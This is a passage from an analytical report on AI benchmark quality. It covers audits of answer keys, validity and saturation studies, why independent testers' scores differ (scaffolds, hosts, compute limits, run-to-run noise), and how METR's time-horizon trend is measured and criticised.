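These rates can't show whether universities, nonprofits or companies write better tests, because nobody sampled benchmarks from each kind of organisation and checked them by the same rules. Auditors picked tests that were famous or had odd results, and famous tests have the most readers to notice mistakes. Several of the tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified, also came from more than one kind of organisation. A fair comparison would need perhaps 20 benchmarks from each kind, with 100 randomly chosen questions per benchmark checked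 by specialists who don't know who wrote them.

### Whether tests measure what they claim

Correcting FrontierMath's answers made it a more accurate test of whether models can solve its problems, but did not establish whether a model that solves them could do a mathematician's job. The widest evidence on such questions is *Measuring what Matters*, for which 29 specialists reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. The Oxford-led team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed them down using keywords, a language model and finally human judgement.

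The reviewers separated a benchmark into the ability it is meant to measure, the task it sets and the way it scores the result. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and a model scores a point if its answer exactly matches the official one. The score is a poor guide to the ability if the task tests that ability poorly or the scoring misjudges how well the model did the task.

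Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they wanted to measure, but almost half of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the test measured what it claimed to, and 32.4% compared models with a human baseline. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used error margins or statistical tests to compare models.

Choosing questions for convenience can also distort a test. In 12.3% of the papers, all the questions came from easily available sources. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was the most popular test in company announcements. AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle large, awkward numbers.

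Judgements about validity are less certain than findings of error. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time on a question with two possible answers and about 68% on one with three. The reviewers also relied on what the papers reported, and a paper can omit the evidence for a good test or contain a persuasive case for a bad one. The most recent papers are from 2024, so the review covers few of the agent benchmarks that companies now promote.

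An earlier review, *BetterBench*, tried to score quality directly. In 2024, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues assessed 24 benchmarks, 16 of them for large general-purpose models. They interviewed more than 20 people, including policymakers, developers and researchers, and settled on 46 criteria, such as whether domain experts helped design the test and whether its code is available. A benchmark got 15 points for meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it and 0 otherwise. At least two members of the team scored each benchmark and had to agree on the result.

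BetterBench found large differences in quality among benchmarks. Most didn't report statistical significance, and most made it hard to repeat the results. But BetterBench rewards good practice and documentation, and its scorers used only what the developers had published, without solving the questions again. A benchmark with many errors in its answer key could therefore score well if it had clear instructions and a listed contact person.

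### Ageing

Even sound and valid tests can become saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in the scores.

Akhtar and colleagues set the squared standard error of a score *s* on a test with *n* questions at *s*(1 − *s*)/√*n*. They add the values for the two models and take the square root to get the uncertainty in the gap between their scores. The saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap divided by this uncertainty. It is close to 1 when the models are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are far apart. They rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of these had an index of at least 0.9.

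The usual formula divides by *n*, but the researchers divided by its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate. This makes the scores look much less certain. For a test with 500 questions on which the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 75%, their formula gives a saturation index of 0.85, which counts as high, while the usual one gives 0.03, which counts as low. When they applied the usual formula to their own data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

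Larger tests had lower saturation. This is partly due to the formula, because more questions reduce uncertainty, which lowers the index for the same scores. Writing more questions is still sensible, as long as somebody checks them. Older benchmarks were saturated more often (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those under two), but the difference was not statistically significant.

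The study's most surprising claim is that tests with hidden questions saturate as much as public ones. If this is right, organisations that keep their questions secret to make their tests last longer gain nothing by it. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily miss a large benefit. Even if secrecy halved the risk of saturation, from 48% to 24%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that two or more of the four were saturated. Secrecy is also meant to prevent contamination, and a hidden test can do that and still saturate because models have learned to do the task.

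Expert-written tests resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues also found documented quality problems, including contamination and wrong answers, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. These were more saturated than the rest, but also almost two years older on average, which gave critics more time to find faults and models more time to improve. Errors can also cause saturation directly. On SWE-bench Verified, models were approaching a ceiling set largely by broken tests.

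### Repairs and old scores

Outsiders found faults in Humanity's Last Exam about six months after its release. Epoch AI announced its review of FrontierMath about 18 months after releasing the first problems, then published a corrected version within five weeks. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release and retired the benchmark instead of repairing it. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro less than a year after its release, but the benchmark belonged to Scale AI, so OpenAI could only withdraw its recommendation.

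Better models are probably one reason so many audits appeared in 2026. A model that can solve a problem can also detect errors in the official solution. OpenAI says faults are much easier to find now than they were even a short time ago. AI helped with OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro and with the audits by Epoch AI and Gabor. Gabor acknowledges that Terminal-Bench 2's creators finished their work before Opus 4.5 came out.

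Correcting a test makes its old scores out of date. If only an official answer was wrong, the tester can mark the saved answers again at almost no cost. If the question itself changes, models have to answer it again. Gabor would like benchmarks to get small, frequent corrections, as software does, with testers rerunning only the tasks that changed. A reader who maintains benchmarks replied that this is harder than it sounds, because companies withdraw old models and a test that keeps changing is less useful for comparing results over the years. Epoch AI dealt with this by publishing the corrected FrontierMath as a new version and keeping the old one available. If OpenAI had listed the faulty tasks in its two audits, anyone with saved results could easily have rescored them without those tasks.

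Koyejo told Stanford HAI that benchmark developers' reaction to his method had been "mixed". Most accepted that tests should be more reliable, but they were often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

Epoch AI has started checking some benchmarks made by others. Its Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart announced in October 2026, rate each benchmark as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to decide. Stewart and a colleague reported that one batch later that month rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, while four more lacked the information for a verdict. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common faults are, but the four without a verdict show how much an outside reviewer depends on what a benchmark's owner releases.

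Ganhotra proposes that anyone who publishes a leaderboard should report with every score how people checked the questions, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce and what they did about leaks. They would also give a separate score for any part of the test that is cleaner than the rest.

Companies have published limited information about the validity of the benchmark scores they report. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk beside the SWE-Bench Pro score and noted evidence of memorisation. Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but the announcement didn't describe the tasks or how anyone had checked them.

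## The same model tested by different organisations

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's internal coding test, but they can run a public benchmark and compare the result with a company's own score, though few do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score.

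Model builders rarely test each other's models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) covers 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In eight of them, the builder reran the rival models under a single setup, and in 22 the builder copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Only eight of the 40 reports include any evaluation by a third party.

### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI's rerun of GPQA Diamond on models from eight companies is one of the few direct checks of self-reported scores. Of the models it had run on the benchmark, Epoch used the best from each company. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed.

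| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

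The standard error indicates how far chance typically moves Epoch's score. Epoch divided each gap by this error, which for GPT-5 gives (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 = 0.55. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 59% of the time (p = 0.59). A gap counts as significant when that probability is below 5%, which requires a ratio beyond about ±2. All eight ratios are between −1 and 1.

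Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare, but its test could easily miss some cases. With a standard error of 2.5 points, a company that inflated its score by five points would still pass about half the time, and one that inflated it by 2.5 points would pass about five times in six.

Across the models, the seven scores that builders reported average 1.1 points above Epoch's, by the author's calculation, with a standard error of about 1.0. (The standard error is the square root of the sum of the seven squared errors, divided by seven.) The 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.9 to 3.1 points, so the data are consistent with a small upward bias but also with none. Six of the seven gaps are positive, but seven coin tosses would give six or more heads about one time in 16. Epoch would need nearly 60 such comparisons to have a good chance of detecting a one-point bias.

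These standard errors are only approximate for comparing the two sets of scores. Much of the uncertainty comes from the small number of questions, since another 198 might be easier or harder. But the companies and Epoch used the same 198, so the questions' difficulty should affect both scores alike, and including this uncertainty makes real gaps harder to detect. Epoch also treated the published scores as exact. Those scores vary from run to run too, and ignoring that variation makes it more likely that a chance difference will be mistaken for a real one.

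Government testers have since matched other published scores. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond result for DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it also reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026.

CAISI did this to check that it had set up the models correctly, which weakens the evidence. A tester who uses a company's score to check their own setup will treat a mismatch as a fault to fix, so their final score is more likely to match the company's. Epoch also describes trying to replicate known scores when it looks for a reliable way to run an open model. Such matches show that the company's score is achievable, but not that an outsider would get it on the first attempt.

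The company's prompt can affect scores a lot. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. That drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the five models CAISI compared on each of the three tests.

### Why honest testers disagree

Organisations agree much less across a wider range of benchmarks. Of the 181 cases where Reuel and colleagues had scores from more than one organisation on the same measure, 94 (51.9%) differed by more than 5% of the scale. Among all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% did, so the disagreement rate depends heavily on which results they count. They also don't adjust their 5% threshold for chance, which can easily produce a gap of that size on a short test.

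Outsiders often can't tell what caused a gap. For 180 pairs that both the builder and a third party had reported, the builders' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as temperature, while the third parties' entries contained 16.6% of them. Some builders may have given these settings in documents the database did not capture.

Prompt wording and temperature are the most obvious differences, but they seem to matter little on simple tests. The four software packages that Epoch AI compared on GPQA Diamond set the temperature at 0, 0.5 or 1 by default. Some tell the model to think step by step, and one asks only for the letter of its answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% with different prompts and temperatures, but its scores varied about as much between repeated runs with identical settings.

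For open models, the company that hosts the model matters more. Many firms sell access to the same open model, and Epoch found that every model it tried scored differently on GPQA Diamond depending on the host. Some hosts returned empty answers or cut them off. One did not receive the instruction about how long to reason, so the model scored the same at all three reasoning settings. Newer models had more of these problems, which makes it harder to test them soon after launch. The experiment overstates the effect on a careful tester's scores because Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it normally avoids in its published results. CAISI avoids outside hosts by running open models on its own servers.

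A fault in the testing software can make a model's score far too low. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. The code for one benchmark cut off each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so the code cut off its responses before they reached an answer. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points.

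Changing the rule for finding the answer in a model's output moved one score by 79.7 points, but most software choices have much smaller effects. Even for that rule, the median change among the affected models was 1.3 points. If two testers' scores differ by tens of points on the same set of questions, a malfunction is therefore a more likely explanation than dishonesty. When the ten models were tested with the same software, nine moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because each model had eight chances to move and closely matched models can change places over a point or two.

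### Larger gaps on agent tasks

Testing an agent also requires a scaffold. In Epoch AI's tests, switching scaffolds changed Kimi K2 Thinking's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points and GPT-5's by up to 11. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a larger effect on the same benchmark. The open model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with the researchers' own simple scaffold and 34.9% with one from another research group.

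An independent score can be much too low because of the scaffold the tester used. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* gives 42% with a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 33% with HAL's general-purpose one. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then tried an updated scaffold that used the company's coding product, and HAL's page for *Claude Code* gives 78%.

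The HAL team spent three days checking Carlini's results, according to its post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. It also corrected a few grading errors by hand, then declared the benchmark solved. The team, which is outside the company that built the model, had underestimated it by at least 35 points, and Carlini, who is from that company, corrected the estimate.

But company scaffolds don't always help. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, compares them with METR's usual general-purpose scaffolds, the simple ReAct for Opus 4.5 and the more elaborate Triframe for GPT-5. METR estimated the uncertainty by resampling its data many times. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither scaffold was clearly better. GPT-5 had a longer one with OpenAI's Codex than with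 Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) barely changed its result.

One likely reason is that people usually use Claude Code and Codex interactively. GPT-5 sometimes ended its work in Codex by offering further help, although no user was present. METR's scaffolds also seem to have suited these models better than CORE-Agent suited Opus 4.5. Because time horizon estimates are uncertain, METR could also have missed a moderate difference.

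Testers must choose whether to give every model the same scaffold or give each model the one it works best with. HAL generally compares models on a common scaffold, and CAIS runs every model on SWE-Bench Pro with the Terminus-2 scaffold. A common scaffold makes the comparison simpler, but it can badly understate what a model can do, as the CORE-Bench case shows. Epoch recommends using a common scaffold to compare models, and using leading products like Claude Code to find out what the best models can do.

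#### Luck, memory and changing methods

Two testers with identical setups will still get different scores. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which should in theory make a model give the same answer every time.

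With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the scores of two testers who each run the benchmark once will differ by 1.7 points on average, and by more than four points about one time in 20. This study used three open models, none among the strongest available, so scores for the leading models may vary less between runs.

Scores also depend on the computer used to run the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's Terminal-Bench 2 scores did not match the official leaderboard. Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut down any task that went over its limit, while the leaderboard's system allowed short overruns.

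Anthropic then ran the same model under six sets of resource limits. The success rate was six points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Raising the limits to as much as three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes and had no clear effect on scores. Raising them further let the model solve more tasks, for example by installing large software packages without running out of memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than three points unless the setups match. The Terminal-Bench team later used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors.

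Companies also change their methods between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* lists such changes for SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500 tasks, removed the tool and turned off reasoning, then turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6. It averaged five runs for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and five again for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used 477 tasks. The author, who also wrote OpenAI's post on the benchmark's flaws, therefore considers the two companies' results not comparable and wants outside organisations to run the tests that companies report at launch.

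Averaging more runs makes a score more precise but doesn't raise it. The missing tasks also seem to have little effect. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, and that leaving them out of the benchmark's official leaderboard would change GPT-5 mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Changes to tools and reasoning are more likely to affect results. Epoch's own scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its scaffold and token limits, and it had to retest key models.

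### Sharing software through Inspect

Testers can avoid some of these differences by using the same software. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, connects to the model, gives it the instructions and scores its answers. Testers can take ready-made benchmarks from its community library, Inspect Evals, instead of writing their own versions. Inspect also records every prompt, answer and score. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) says Epoch publishes such records along with its code, so anyone who doubts a score can look for the questions where something went wrong.

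Epoch, METR and CAISI all use Inspect. CAISI's agents run in Inspect's built-in scaffold, a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Epoch and METR also run company scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, through an add-on to Inspect, which makes it much easier to compare them with the testers' own.

Inspect still leaves many choices to the tester. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI uses 489 tasks and Epoch uses 484. CAISI gives an agent 500,000 tokens per task, but counts most input tokens as only a fraction of a token each. Epoch allows two million, plus another 20 million for rereading earlier text. CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token limits. Nobody seems to have measured how much closer scores become when testers switch to Inspect.

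Shared software can also spread mistakes, because if a library scores an answer wrongly, everyone who uses it will get the same wrong result and their agreement will look like confirmation. Detailed records help evaluators find such mistakes. METR read the logs of tasks on which the company scaffolds had done unusually badly, and found that its own scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

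### Accurate scores on selected tests

A company can publish accurate scores and still give a flattering picture by choosing which tests to report. In the results DeepSeek published, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In CAISI's tests, it performed closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old, even though CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score.

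In CAISI's tests on that benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. But on PortBench, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus 60%. Z.ai described the coding ability of GLM-5.2 as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but in CAISI's tests it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 also scored 12 points lower than Opus 4.8 on the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

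CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But it is a US government body comparing Chinese models with American ones, and it wrote PortBench itself. It keeps PortBench's tasks private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

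## Who tracks AI progress over time

CAISI needed older models' scores on the same tests to show that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like an eight-month-old American model. Such records are hard to maintain because newer models score near the maximum on old benchmarks and companies withdraw old models. Two nonprofits maintain the best-known records. METR estimates how long a task each model can complete, and Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale.

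### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by timing how long people take to complete tasks. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from about a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four file names, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

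METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asked them to complete tasks as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The team collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. It had to rely on researchers' estimates of length for 21 tasks.

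Each model then attempts each task several times, using a scaffold, and METR's software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, and the slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

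Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so the log-odds of success are −1.2 and the model succeeds about 23% of the time. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.39. The task must therefore be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours, which makes the model's 80% horizon about 48 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

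The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often mistake it for the length of time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it does not have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes the series, gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

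The human times measure how long a task takes a newcomer. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make real repairs to METR's own software as the people who normally maintained it. If that ratio holds elsewhere, a job that takes a contractor four hours would take someone who knows the software between 13 and 48 minutes.

### From two seconds to sixteen hours

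Time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and found that the horizons doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). They trusted this rate more than any one model's horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks would lower every model's horizon but leave the growth rate much the same.

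METR revised the series in January 2026. According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. Many of the tasks it changed or removed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. METR also moved from its own testing software to Inspect, which had a fairly small effect on the results. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

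The new tasks changed some time horizons a lot, even though the models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6. Horizons mostly rose for recent models and fell for the oldest ones in the comparison, so the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which is hard to avoid without a fixed rule for choosing tasks.

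METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and some very old ones would have needed a different scaffold. When METR used its earlier estimates for the rest, the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

A doubling time of *d* days multiplies the horizon by 2^(365/*d*) in a year, so modest changes in *d* matter a great deal.

| Estimate | Models | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
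|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, 170 tasks | 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 revision, 228 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 revision, 228 tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | Recent | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

A 12-hour horizon would reach about 130 hours, or three weeks of full-time work, after two years of growth at the first rate. At the last rate, it would reach about 1,200 hours, or seven months of full-time work.

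In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

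The top of that interval is more than twice the length of METR's longest task. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, and Opus 4.6 was already solving many of the longest ones. Beyond the longest tasks, the estimate depends mainly on the shape of the curve. In April, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that "the most famous chart in AI" might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

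### Longer tasks and questions of judgement

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. It presents results on abilities that matter for automating AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than its original ones, and also more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded.

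Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if the bar is lower than what METR would need for its own work, but the article doesn't define the bar.

Newsroom America also writes that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original study reported seven months, and four is closer to the trend since 2023 in the January revision.

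METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. One reason is that a person has to judge each answer, so METR can't run a thousand attempts overnight and have a program mark them. Progress may also differ between tasks that a program can mark and those that need a human judge. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded. Tasks that a computer can check are also convenient for measuring time horizons, so those measurements may follow the kind of work on which AI is improving fastest.

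Some evidence for this comes from outside METR. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in several measures of AI capability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration in WeirdML V2, a test on which models had no outside tools. Epoch AI cautions that it could have missed a change there, because it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models arrived.

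METR has also begun to use evidence other than tests. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on information from inside the company.

### A reliable trend with unreliable points

Nine days after the November update, ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, published a useful check of the series, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026). METR treats each task's human time as exact. The check instead allows for the small number of attempts behind most of these times, the people who tried and failed, and the tasks whose times were only estimated.

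The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. This makes sense because slow workers are more likely to give up, so averaging only the successful times makes a task look shorter than it is. In the original study, nearly half of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks failed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could then be anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

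The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the estimates for individual models. If METR's contractors were all twice as slow as they should be, every task would look twice as long and every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, whose times would be too short for an ordinary professional. The horizon would then be growing faster than METR estimates. Outsiders can't check this, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test it.

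METR has published some of the most detailed criticism of its own numbers. In March, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks in the set, since extreme values in noisy data usually partly reflect error. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction of 60% or none at all.

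METR had also found a mistake in its method earlier that month. The fitting program penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, whose 50% point lies near the longest available tasks, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

When a logistic curve is fitted to a model's results, better performance on short tasks can lower its 50% horizon. The curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, so it has to flatten to fit occasional failures. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded every time on tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

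Without the tasks that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by 5% to 10%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop comes from a few research-engineering tasks in RE-Bench, a type of task on which it seems to do particularly well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can change one model's horizon.

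Two statisticians at Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian, examined whether the time a task takes humans is a good measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), they reanalysed 26 models' results on METR's 228 tasks. METR assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, but they allowed that amount to vary. METR's assumption roughly held for most task lengths, but between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models.

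Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Going from two to 30 minutes took relatively little improvement, yet it counts as nearly four doublings, or more than two years of progress at the original rate. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted results held back from the fitting better than METR's did. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But if the same proportional increase takes more improvement at some lengths than at others, steady exponential growth in horizons doesn't establish steady progress in ability.

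*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, extends this objection to every measure of AI capability. It argues that none of them works like a thermometer, on which every degree is the same amount of warming, and that there is therefore no firm answer to whether AI itself is improving exponentially. The objection seems right, but it is less serious for people interested in task length itself. An employer may not care whether the step from one hour to two was "bigger" than the step from two to four.

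### Forecasts and office work

The criticism of METR's series matters because many people use the series to predict what AI will do next. The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to forecast a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At tenfold growth a year, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon from February 2026 would reach 167 hours in spring 2027. Past data can't settle which forecast is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes four reasonable statistical models that fit the January 2026 data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

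Horizons on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's series with data from OpenAI and Google on how their models perform on real work inside the companies. He finds that at 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In his most extreme comparison, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

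Part of this gap probably comes from how Naam made the comparison. He reconstructed his larger numbers from the models' positions on Epoch AI's index instead of using METR measurements. The numbers also use the 80% horizon, the weaker of METR's two estimates. METR (2026) explains that a two-parameter curve can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately, so better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. METR had not switched to a more flexible curve, partly because the 80% figure was "kind of an afterthought". Real work may include jobs that nobody could complete as written. If these made up more than a fifth of the total, even a perfect model would have trouble reaching 80%.

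The time a task takes also depends on who does it. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the companies measured tasks by how long their own experienced staff would need, that difference would explain much of a 33-fold gap, but would still leave a factor of between two and seven. The messiness of the tasks could account for some of the rest. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on tasks with unclear feedback or changing conditions than on tidy tasks of the same length, although performance on both had improved at similar rates.

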